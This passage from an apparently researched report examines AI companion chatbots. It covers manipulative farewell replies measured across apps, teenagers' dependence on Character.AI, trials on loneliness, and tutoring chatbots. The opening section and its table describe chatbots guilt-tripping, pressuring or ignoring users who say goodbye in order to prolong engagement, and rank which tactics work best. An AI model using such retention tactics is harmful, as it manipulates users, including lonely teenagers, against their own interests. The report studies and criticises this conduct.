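The researchers then tested six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They collected 200 replies per app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In a later experiment, 1,161 American adults with an average age of 42 chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of five manipulative replies or a neutral one. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

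| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the reply (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 |
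| Holding the user back | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | n/a | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic. Manipulative replies followed 59 percent of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI and 13.5 percent on Chai. The most often quoted figure, 37.4 percent, is the average for those five apps. The sixth app, a wellbeing product called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, and including it lowers the average to about 31 percent. A program played the user in short first chats, so real users with long histories might see more manipulative replies or fewer.

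The most effective reply in the experiment kept people for about 80 seconds longer and drew out three or four messages. Some of that is almost automatic, since anyone told there is "one more thing" will ask what it is. De Freitas and colleagues summarise the result as a boost in engagement of up to 14 times, which is accurate but sounds larger than it is because people who received the neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. They also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent were polite about it. One reassured a chatbot that claimed to fear being alone, and told it to take care of itself.

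Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. Another experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that the hint worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, so it does not require a bond with the chatbot. Guilt had no measurable effect, but the participants had only just started using the chatbot. A teenager who has talked to the same character for a year might well feel guilty. De Freitas and colleagues leave adolescents to future research.

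It is unclear how much of this companies intend. A model playing a possessive boyfriend may produce a possessive goodbye because that fits the role, and De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the tactics came from the developers' instructions, training or something else. The text on a deletion screen is easier to attribute to the company. Shen and colleagues quote Character.AI's warning to users closing their accounts, which said they would lose "the love that we shared".

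Companies have a financial motive to use these features, because companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. Apps that carry adverts earn more when users visit more often, and HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advert each time the user opens a chat. With a flat subscription, each reply adds to the company's computing costs, and the company gains only if the customer renews. It should therefore want to avoid replies that drive people away. To test which replies might do so, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults an imaginary exchange and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the chatbot tried to hold the user back, and 70 after it said it needed the user. It was 43 after the chatbot hinted at one more thing, no higher than after the neutral goodbye. That hint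 was the most effective tactic and also the least likely to lose the company a customer, so market pressure alone probably won't lead companies to drop it.

### What teenagers write about depending on Character.AI

The most detailed evidence on adolescents comes from *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Drexel University. The researchers searched posts from the Character.AI forum on Reddit between January 2023 and April 2025 for words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach" and "quit", and found 6,133 posts. After removing duplicates and deleted posts, they used a language model to pick out posts by people who seemed to be 13 to 17. They checked the results by hand and kept 318 posts from 291 accounts. They describe the posters as teenagers who disclosed their age, but the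 model's instructions also allowed it to infer age from strong clues.

One researcher then labelled each passage in the posts by theme and discussed the labels with the team. The themes for why teenagers started and stopped came from the posts themselves. The researcher used six components of behavioural addiction, set out by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, as the themes for dependence. The researchers paraphrased the posts they published so that nobody could trace them.

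| Component | Meaning | What one teenager described | Most common theme (posts out of 318) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The activity clashes with other parts of life or with the wish to stop | Spending breaks and lunch on the app and skipping classes for it | Frustration with their own use (60) |
| Salience | It dominates thoughts and behaviour | Thinking all day about a character and considering her a girlfriend | Attachment to bots (43) |
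| Withdrawal | Stopping causes distress | Deleting the app, then feeling they had abandoned the characters | Upset at changes to the app (22) |
| Relapse | The person returns after trying to stop | Reinstalling the app soon after each attempt to quit, at 15 | Returning after quitting (15) |
| Tolerance | The person needs more for the same effect | Using it occasionally, then daily as depression set in | Use that began innocently (13) |
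| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | Asking bots for comfort and encouragement | Improving mood (13) |

The evidence is stronger for some components than for others. Skipping classes is plainly a conflict, and repeated reinstallation shows trouble stopping. But a teenager who is annoyed by an update may think the product has got worse, and only five posts described dwelling on the app after quitting. Using a chatbot more during a depression is not necessarily tolerance, since the person may want more comfort because they feel worse. The researchers also counted themes across the whole collection of posts and did not report how many teenagers showed all six components, or even three.

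Most posts gave no reason for starting. Among those that did, the most common reasons were coping with stress or distress (39 posts), loneliness (24) and mental health support (13). Several teenagers had created parents for themselves, including a father figure, and one started after a girlfriend broke up with them. Ten posts mentioned creative writing and eight mentioned entertainment, so heavy use can also begin as a hobby. One teenager wrote that it was hard to pull away "when the possibilities feel endless".

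Teenagers who wanted to stop had usually realised that the app was harming them, for example by cutting into their sleep, lowering their grades or taking up a summer they could have spent with people. They described such a realisation in 40 posts and asked for advice on quitting in 36, though this doesn't mean that they managed to quit. In 18 posts, use fell after the teenager made friends, began a relationship or became busy with something else. In another 17, teenagers attributed the fall to stricter content filters, which had made the characters dull or blocked even a hug.

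Shen and colleagues' collection, which covers all ages, suggests that deleting the app is not enough for many people. In 13 entries, users said that trying to break the habit had helped, and in 15 they said it had not. Replacing the chatbot with something similar, such as writing stories, drawing or another hobby, helped in 18 of 19 entries. Among users who reported spending more time with people, it helped all four who were attached to a companion and none of the three who were absorbed in role-play. Those numbers are tiny, but a good substitute probably depends on what the person was getting from the chatbot.

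None of these counts can show how common dependence is. The researchers searched a forum for enthusiasts for words like "addict" and found people worried enough to write. Teenagers who use Character.AI for half an hour and forget about it have no reason to post, and neither do those who are dependent but haven't noticed. The posters' ages are also unverified. The posts do show that some young people struggle to stop, and what that struggle is like.

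### Memory and identity in a larger collection

Two of the Drexel researchers and a new colleague began a later study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. Keyword filters and a language model narrowed these to posts that seemed to come from teenagers. The model then extracted quotations, and software checked them word for word against the originals, leaving 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. A program grouped quotations with similar meanings, and the researchers reviewed the groups and settled on 53 topics. More than a third of the quotations fitted no group. The posts may overlap with those in the earlier study, and the ages are again inferred, so this larger collection still can't show how common any of these topics is.

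Its main contribution is on memory. Users treated a chatbot's memory as a shared past and worked to maintain it by writing reminders, correcting forgotten details and copying old conversations into new accounts. When an update changed how a character spoke, one user described the character as dead. Another kept renewing a paid plan because losing access "felt unbearable". In these accounts, memory matters more because it makes a chatbot hard to replace than because it is convenient. A four-week trial would have difficulty detecting this.

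Some posts described confusion between the chats and ordinary life. One user sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened offline or in a chat. Others noticed themselves becoming more like the characters they played, which the researchers call identity bleed, and one was uncomfortable with how close the resemblance had become. Trying on identities is a normal part of adolescence, and it helped some users. One tried different pronouns in a chat, found it less awkward than with a person, and came to understand their gender better. The posts can't show whether the chatbot caused lasting changes, or how often users welcome such changes.

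The researchers propose that a chatbot feels like a partner who gives something back when it responds to what the user has just said, seems to share a history with them, and has a recognisable personality. Users can feel this even when they know the chatbot is artificial. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". De Freitas and colleagues did not find this guilt among adults who had used their chatbot for 15 minutes.

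### Whether to call it addiction

Many of the teenagers call themselves addicted, and there are serious arguments for taking the word literally. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder, in which a person loses control over gaming, puts it ahead of other activities and continues despite harm, typically for a year. Some of the posts describe a similar pattern. Shen and colleagues argue that refusing to name the problem could leave people without help. They answer critics who see too little evidence of real harm by pointing out that, of the 197 entries in their collection that mentioned symptoms, 63 described conflict with work, school or other activities.

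That reply is only partly convincing, because Shen and colleagues had selected entries by people who considered themselves addicted. The entries show that some people see themselves this way, but don't establish that they have a distinct disorder. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Griffiths's components can also describe healthy enthusiasm. A girl who loves the violin may think about it all day, play it to cheer herself up and practise more each year, showing salience, mood modification and something that looks like tolerance. Serious harm and an inability to stop would distinguish addiction from her enthusiasm, but a single Reddit post is weak evidence of either.

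Attachment may explain some of the same behaviour. After Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal while acknowledging that it may not be clinically diagnosable. But people also grieve when a friend moves away, because they were attached to the friend. In Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, Namvarpour says that stepping away "can feel like distancing from something meaningful". If that is right, taking the chatbot away as though it were a bad habit would leave a lonely teenager just as lonely, and possibly grieving.

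Researchers have begun to develop questionnaires for AI dependence, several of them for undergraduates, according to *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*. Studies that followed adolescents for a year and recorded harm as well as use would do more to settle whether such dependence is a disorder. Until then, "emotional dependence" is the safer term because it does not assume one, though teenagers who can't stop still need help. The Drexel researchers similarly write mostly of "overreliance".

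### CARE: designing for an easier exit

Namvarpour and colleagues used the 318 posts to derive a design framework called CARE, which stands for comprehensive needs, attachment-awareness, respectful empathy and ease of exit.

Comprehensive needs means planning for the reasons teenagers use a chatbot, including loneliness, even if the company sells it as entertainment. Attachment-awareness means not assuming that every user has loving parents and good friends, and not answering an attempt at closeness with an impersonal stock message. Respectful empathy means that the chatbot is supportive but honest about not being human. For example, it could point out that a student kept going with a hard assignment, without claiming to feel proud. For ease of exit, the researchers suggest natural stopping points, a way to save a story before leaving, usage tracking and gentle suggestions to spend time with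 other people.

The later Drexel paper applies the framework to memory. Users should be able to see, correct, delete and export what a chatbot has stored about them, and a character should never express jealousy or distress when someone leaves. The researchers recognise that export has a drawback, because a teenager who has the complete history of a relationship may become more attached to it.

Nobody has tested whether CARE reduces dependence, and its principles can conflict. The researchers object to sudden restrictions because these can cause grief and leave the original need unmet. That objection is also relevant to Character.AI's decision to restrict open-ended chat for under-18s from November 2025. Yet some teenagers in the researchers' collection stopped using the app because filters had made it boring, and someone who has failed to quit several times may welcome that result.

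Letting users leave without resistance has the most evidence behind it and is probably the easiest measure to adopt. Flourish did not try to keep any simulated user from leaving. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, adults who received a plain goodbye typically left within seconds.

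## What regular companion use does to loneliness and dependence

Some of the teenagers who wrote on Reddit about struggling to quit Character.AI also wrote that they were lonely. We can't tell from their posts whether the app made them lonelier, comforted them, or mostly attracted people who were already lonely. If the app causes loneliness, cutting down should help. If it comforts a lonely teenager, cutting down without offering anything else could make things worse. If lonely teenagers just use it more, heavy use is a symptom, and the loneliness itself needs attention. More than one of these can be true of the same person, because an app could comfort someone in the moment and still leave them with fewer friends months later.

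A single survey of users is weak evidence of how companion use affects loneliness. A Stanford team studied 1,131 American users of Character.AI, some of whom donated their chats. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* reports that fewer than 12 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, yet more than half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* suggests that people with few friends may turn to intensive companion use, then see other people less and become lonelier, which reinforces the pattern. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions had better wellbeing, with the strongest link among the loneliest.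 Both results are correlations, so they don't show whether companion use caused these differences.

### How researchers measure loneliness and dependence

Loneliness is the gap between the company people have and the company they want, so researchers have to ask people about it. A common questionnaire, the three-item UCLA scale, asks how often someone lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 for "hardly ever", 2 for "some of the time" or 3 for "often", so totals range from 3 to 9. Researchers can also count events, such as how many dinners a person ate alone in the past week. These counts don't measure how the person felt about eating alone, but they are harder to distort by accident.

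Dependence is harder to measure. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial with adults in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI measured emotional dependence with the ADS-9, a nine-item scale of affective dependence, and problematic use with the PCUS, a scale of problematic ChatGPT use. Both run from 1 to 5. Scales of emotional dependence typically ask how far people agree with statements like "I feel anxious when I can't talk to it", while scales of problematic use have statements more like "I have tried to use it less and failed" or "It gets in the way of my work". A user could score high on only one. For example, a girl who stays up role-playing until 3 a.m. because the story is exciting has problematic use without much emotional dependence. A boy who chats for ten minutes each evening but panics during an outage is emotionally dependent,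 with little problematic use.

Researchers usually report a group's average score. A rise in the average from 1.2 to 1.4 on a five-point scale does not necessarily mean that anyone has become dependent. Most people's scores may have risen a little, or a few people's may have risen a lot, which would be more worrying.

### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a set of studies published in the Journal of Consumer Research in 2026. In one experiment, participants rated how lonely they felt before and after a single session in which they talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the other person did, and more than the videos. The researchers also told one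 group that their chatbot was human, to separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of believing the partner was human.

Participants underestimated how much the companion would help them. The researchers take this to suggest that lonely people may be avoiding something useful, which is a fair inference, at least for a single conversation.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* summarises another experiment, which compared three chatbots. One instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness. One that was helpful without showing empathy reduced it slightly, and one that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat reduced it most. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to "feeling heard", the sense of being understood and taken seriously, and less to how competently the chatbot conversed.

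In a longer experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and their loneliness consistently fell compared with a control group. To check that asking about loneliness beforehand had not influenced the answers, the researchers repeated the main comparison but asked about it only at the end. They still found a benefit.

A week is still short, and in most of these experiments people reported their loneliness soon after a friendly conversation. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for an evening, but they don't show whether it reduces loneliness over a month.

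### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues ran a longer study with people close to school age. They recruited 296 first-semester university students, many of whom had just left their friends behind. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted "Sam", a chatbot built to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Others texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All completed the UCLA loneliness scale before the start and on day 15.

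Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing a sentence in a journal, though students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after journaling. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suggests that students who chatted with Sam missed the chance to give support back, since students were more likely to return care when texting a person. Another possible explanation is that two new students at the same university can meet for coffee, and by the second week they know each other. When the study ended, the students with a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by those with the chatbot.

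*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, the thesis version (Li, 2025), calls this initial evidence, which is about right. With about 100 students in each group, comparing final scores alone would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for starting scores makes smaller differences detectable, but Sam could still have helped or harmed students a little without the researchers noticing. The researchers say they did not find the chatbot harmful. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, adds that university students have plenty of people around them, and that a chatbot might do more for someone who is truly isolated.

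### A month of personal conversations in France

A much larger trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), did find harm. The three economists studied French adults, 12,365 of them according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). They asked a randomly chosen half to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, and the other half to carry on as usual. Participants chose their own tool, such as ChatGPT or the French assistant Le Chat, so most were probably using general-purpose chatbots as companions.

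The people assigned to the conversations ended the month lonelier than the control group. They were also less satisfied with life, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant, and on average more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan the economists published beforehand, sets out why the result could have gone either way. Talking to a chatbot about personal matters might help people put their worries into words, or it might lead them to dwell on problems without solving them. The chatbot might also calm people down and make it easier to see friends, or it might replace those friends. The results fit the pessimistic prediction in both cases. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation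 may sometimes reinforce grievances and leave a person a little less inclined to go out or call somebody. He was speculating, because the team never saw what anyone wrote.

This is the strongest evidence so far that regular companion use can make ordinary adults lonelier. The team chose its outcome measures before starting, and planned to correct for testing several of them and to run an intention-to-treat analysis. The count of dinners is useful because it depends less on mood than a loneliness rating does.

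The trial was designed to detect very small effects. The team planned for 8,000 people to finish, which would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A difference of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A statistically significant effect in this trial could therefore be too small for any one person to notice, although it would still matter across millions of users.

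The comparison group had no set activity, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of thinking about one's troubles every day. If a third group had kept a diary for 28 days, it might also have become gloomier. Participants talked to the AI because researchers had asked them to, which may feel different from choosing to open an app on a bad evening. In Kirk and colleagues' British trial, a month of personal conversations seemed neither to help nor to harm. Fréget and colleagues had several times as many participants and a different control group, so a small harm could appear in one trial and not in the other.

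### How the MIT and OpenAI finding changed

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial in this field, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups, which used ChatGPT for four weeks. Each group had one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

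The first version appeared in March 2025 and attracted wide press coverage. Its discussion began with the finding that participants were on average less lonely after the study, especially with the engaging voice, but that long daily use could reinforce bad outcomes such as seeing people less. In the latest version, neither the mode nor the type of conversation has a significant effect. The remaining finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had.

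The encouraging early results on loneliness were weak evidence. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not measure how lonely participants would have been after four weeks without one. The apparent advantage of the engaging voice came from one of many comparisons, so it could easily have been due to chance.

The finding about heavy use remains, but it does not come from the randomised part of the trial. The researchers assigned the voice and topic, but participants decided how long to talk. In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a critique of the first version, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues point out that lonelier people may have talked for longer. They add that average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and that even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. They doubt that so little conversation could make people noticeably lonelier or more dependent.

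One of Ophir and colleagues' arguments is weaker than it looks, because the analysis they criticise takes starting loneliness scores into account. They imagine a participant, Jonny, who starts with the highest possible score, 32, and uses the chatbot heavily. He improves to 22 but is still lonelier than most. They argue that his result would count against the chatbot because the analysis predicts final scores instead of changes. But the analysis would predict a final score near the top of the scale for somebody who began at 32, so Jonny's 22 would count in the chatbot's favour.

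Their broader objection still holds. A questionnaire measures starting loneliness imperfectly, so some of the original difference between light and heavy users will remain after the adjustment. Events during the trial can also affect both chatbot use and loneliness. A man whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to the chatbot for longer and finish the month lonelier, and adjusting for his score on the first day can't account for that. Ophir and colleagues do not conclude that chatbots are safe. A trial of four weeks at five minutes a day can't show what a year at two hours a day would do.

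### Why the trials reach different answers

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | Adults | One conversation | A person, videos or nothing | Fell about as much as with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Adults | 7 days | A control group | Fell |
| Li and colleagues | 296 first-year students | 2 weeks | An unfamiliar student or a journal | Same as with a journal |
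| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | No significant difference between versions |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 28 days | Usual life | Rose |

Much of the disagreement may come from when the researchers measured loneliness. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 50 out of 100 each evening, falls to 40 while she talks to a chatbot, and returns to 50 the next day. A researcher who asks her after every conversation will record relief each time, while one who compares the start of the month with the end will record no change. If her evening loneliness instead rose by 0.2 points each day, she would be more than five points lonelier after four weeks, even if she still felt better after every chat.

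The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. For 15 minutes, a chatbot and a stranger can both offer much the same pleasant conversation, but over two weeks the stranger can become a friend. The French trial compared the chatbot with everything people normally do in a month, including having dinner with others. A chatbot may do some good if it replaces an evening of videos but harm if it replaces a phone call.

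Results also differ between outcomes. Li's students had better moods without becoming less lonely, and the French participants enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier on average. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that a starving person should eat chips, but that chips shouldn't replace meals. Her comparison fits the evidence on people with ordinary social lives. Whether it applies to severely lonely people is unclear, and Dunn calls that question urgent. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. But people often join such programmes when they feel particularly low, and some would have felt better anyway.

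### Following the same people for a year

Trials rarely last longer than a month, so researchers also survey the same people repeatedly. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). The participants, whose average age was 40, could answer up to four surveys over 12 months. In each, they reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for example for companionship or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Between 26 and 30 percent reported some social use in any given survey.

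Repeated surveys help because causes come before effects. In its simplest form, the analysis uses two equations:

*use in May = a × use in January + b × loneliness in January*

*loneliness in May = c × loneliness in January + d × use in January*

The number *b* shows whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use. It is positive if, of two people who used chatbots equally in January, the lonelier one tends to use them more in May. The number *d* shows the reverse, whether the heavier user of two people who were equally lonely in January tends to be lonelier in May. More careful analyses compare people with their own average over the year, so that people who are always both lonely and heavy users don't create a link by themselves.

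Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people whose social use went up tended to feel more isolated four months after that. When the researchers replaced the single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more use, but use no longer predicted feeling less connected.

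The evidence that lonely adults turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Dunn's explanation for why the two measures gave different results is that people's sense of being socially connected is a stable part of how they see themselves, which a few months with a chatbot are unlikely to change, while feelings of isolation come and go. That is plausible, and the French trial, which used a stronger method, also pointed toward harm. But a link that appears with one question and not with a fuller measure could also be due to chance, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

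Timing cannot rule out a hidden cause that changes during the year. A slow falling-out with a group of friends might lead someone to a chatbot in the spring and leave them isolated by the autumn, even if the chatbot had no effect. To check for some of these causes, the researchers asked about events such as moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that such events were not followed by more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the pattern. Asking about events would miss depression that develops gradually.

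Surveys four months apart could also miss short-term benefits. If chatbots help for a day but hurt over several weeks, the surveys will mostly pick up the harm. Fewer than half of the participants (979) completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have been lonelier or busier than those who stayed.

### What large surveys of young people add

The studies of minors are large, but most collected data at only one point in time. Kamilla Bonnesen and colleagues at the University of Ottawa analysed anonymous answers from 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12, roughly ages 9 to 18, in four Ontario school boards. The pupils answered at school between May 2025 and March 2026. The university's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that about 21 percent had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. These pupils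 felt lonelier and less sure that they mattered to other people, and 57.7 percent of them met the study's criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2 percent of the others.

The first group's rate is nearly double the second's. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, whether pupils felt they mattered and their use of AI for schoolwork, the rate among pupils who turned to chatbots was 26 percent higher. Most of the gap is therefore associated with these other factors, probably loneliness above all.

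If lonely pupils are both more distressed and more likely to open a chatbot, the adjustment behind the smaller figure rightly removes a misleading part of the link. But if chatbots make pupils lonelier and that loneliness distresses them, the adjustment hides part of the harm. One survey can't show which is happening, and Bonnesen says the results don't mean AI is causing the problems. She suggests treating such use as a sign that a young person may need more human support.

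Chatbot use is a useful but incomplete sign of serious emotional problems. The published percentages imply that roughly two-thirds of pupils with such problems had not turned to a chatbot, so a school that looked only for chatbot use would miss most of them. It would also pick out many pupils without serious problems, since more than four in ten of those who had turned to a chatbot fell below the threshold.

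A survey by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital covers more countries but slightly older people. It included more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, many of them adults, in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

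About 93 percent of the young people in the survey had at least one strong friendship in person, and 33 percent used an AI companion. Even if all of the 7 percent without such a friendship used a companion, at least 26 of the 33 percent, or nearly four in five users, would have a close friend. It is therefore unlikely that young people use companions mainly because they have nobody. This doesn't contradict the link between companion use and loneliness, because people can have a good friend and still be lonely, for example if the friend goes to another school.

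Researchers have started to follow students over time. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a study that uses three surveys to test two ways chatbot support might affect loneliness. The support might make up for missing company and leave a student less lonely. It might also get the student used to conversations without social risk, which would make real ones more uncomfortable and increase loneliness later. The same design would suit studies in secondary schools.

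### What may carry over from adults to teenagers

The short-term relief seen in adults very probably extends to teenagers, who say they open these apps to feel better and who also need to feel heard. Distress probably also leads some teenagers to chatbots. Folk and Dunn found that pattern over time in adults, and the Ontario results are what we would expect if it held for pupils.

The increase in loneliness is harder to generalize from adults to teenagers. Adults who live alone decide each evening whether to see anybody, and a chatbot can influence that decision. Most 13-year-olds eat dinner with their family and see classmates five days a week, whether or not they want to. This regular contact could protect them, but it could also hide the harm, since a pupil can sit in a full canteen looking at a phone and talk to nobody. A study of teenagers would need to measure different things, such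 as how many messages they send to friends, how many invitations they accept or whom they tell about a bad day.

There are also reasons to expect larger effects in teenagers. If chatbots displace the conversations teenagers learn from, as Ha's group fears, a four-week trial would not capture the consequences. Some of the teenagers on Reddit also seem to have used chatbots much more than the adults in the MIT and OpenAI trial. They described giving up lessons and sleep, while the adults averaged about five minutes a day, too little to show much about heavy use at any age.

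De Freitas, whose results are the most encouraging, is cautious about young users. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that he considers young people, especially young men in their teens and twenties, among the loneliest groups, and thinks chatbots aimed at them would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

Li's trial probably offers the most practical lesson for schools, because its participants had just left school and its most effective treatment needed no AI. A school could pair new pupils to exchange a few messages a day, with an adult supervising. Younger pupils might find this more awkward than university students did, and some would get an unkind partner, so it needs testing before anyone recommends it widely.

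Researchers would struggle to justify assigning lonely 13-year-olds to an AI companion for a year to see whether they get worse. They could instead recruit teenagers who already use one heavily and want to cut down, and randomly choose who gets help now and who gets it two months later. Ophir and colleagues ask for trials that vary the amount of use in this way. If the group helped first saw more of their friends and felt less lonely, the app was probably part of the problem. If they only missed it, they would need something better to replace it.

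## Giving answers or giving hints: what students can do afterwards

Learning dependence is easier to test than emotional dependence. Researchers can let students practise with a chatbot, take it away and set an exam, sometimes within a single lesson. Few parents would object, since exams without help are normal at school. In the best-known trial, students whose chatbot gave them answers did worse in the exam than students who had practised with only their books and notes, while students whose chatbot gave hints did about as well as the group without a chatbot.

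### Why practice has to take some effort

A student who solves an equation alone has to recall a rule, decide whether it applies, and notice and fix any mistakes. Recalling something also strengthens the memory of it, usually more than rereading does. A boy who covers up a list of French verbs and tests himself makes more mistakes than one who reads down the list, but he is likely to remember more of it the next week. Psychologists call obstacles like this "desirable difficulties" because they improve learning even though students perform worse during practice.

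In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) applies to chatbots the idea that people learn partly through effort. If that is right, a chatbot that takes over the effort also takes away some of the learning, even if the finished work looks good.

Calculators also save effort, but a student who multiplies with one still has to work out what to multiply and whether the result makes sense. A student who pastes a word problem into a chatbot and copies the reply skips the planning and checking as well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with hardly any scrutiny.

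More effort does not always help students learn. A student who doesn't understand what a slope is can stare at a graph for twenty minutes and learn nothing, and would do better with a worked example. Scaffolding is temporary help that the tutor withdraws as the student becomes able to work without it. It is meant to keep a problem hard enough to be useful but not too hard for the student to solve.

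### One algebra problem with two chatbots

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, compared a chatbot that gives answers with a guarded tutor, which was instructed to give hints or questions instead of full answers. In one practice problem, 11th-grade students had to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The two conversations described here are invented but follow the instructions the researchers gave each chatbot.

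Suppose a student pastes a problem about parallel lines into a chatbot and asks for the answer. The chatbot explains that the given line has a slope of 2/3, that parallel lines have equal slopes, and that the new line is therefore y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The student copies the last line and gets full marks. A more conscientious student might read the whole explanation and find every step obvious, but following a step is much easier than thinking of it.

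In the second conversation, the student asks for the answer and the guarded tutor asks what they know about the slopes of parallel lines. The student remembers that the slopes are equal, but says the slope of this line is 2, a common mistake because 2 is the number in front of x. The tutor hints that this number is the slope only when y stands alone on one side. The student rearranges the equation to y = (2/3)x + 5/3 and corrects the slope to 2/3, then gets stuck. When another question doesn't help, the tutor supplies part of the next step, y − 3 = (2/3)(x − __), and asks what belongs in the gap.

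The student forgets the minus sign, writes 2 instead of −2, and gets 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The tutor suggests comparing this with the line in the question. They are the same line, so something must be wrong. The student then sees that x − (−2) is x + 2 and gets 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

| Step | Student's thinking with the answer-giving chatbot | Guarded tutor's move | Student's thinking with the guarded tutor |
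|---|---|---|---|
| Relate the two slopes | None needed | Question | Recalls the rule |
| Find the slope | None needed | Hint | Rearranges the equation and sees why 2 was wrong |
| Set up the new line | None needed | Partial step | Chooses the missing number |
| Simplify and check | Copies the last line | Question | Does the algebra, notices the contradiction and finds the sign error |

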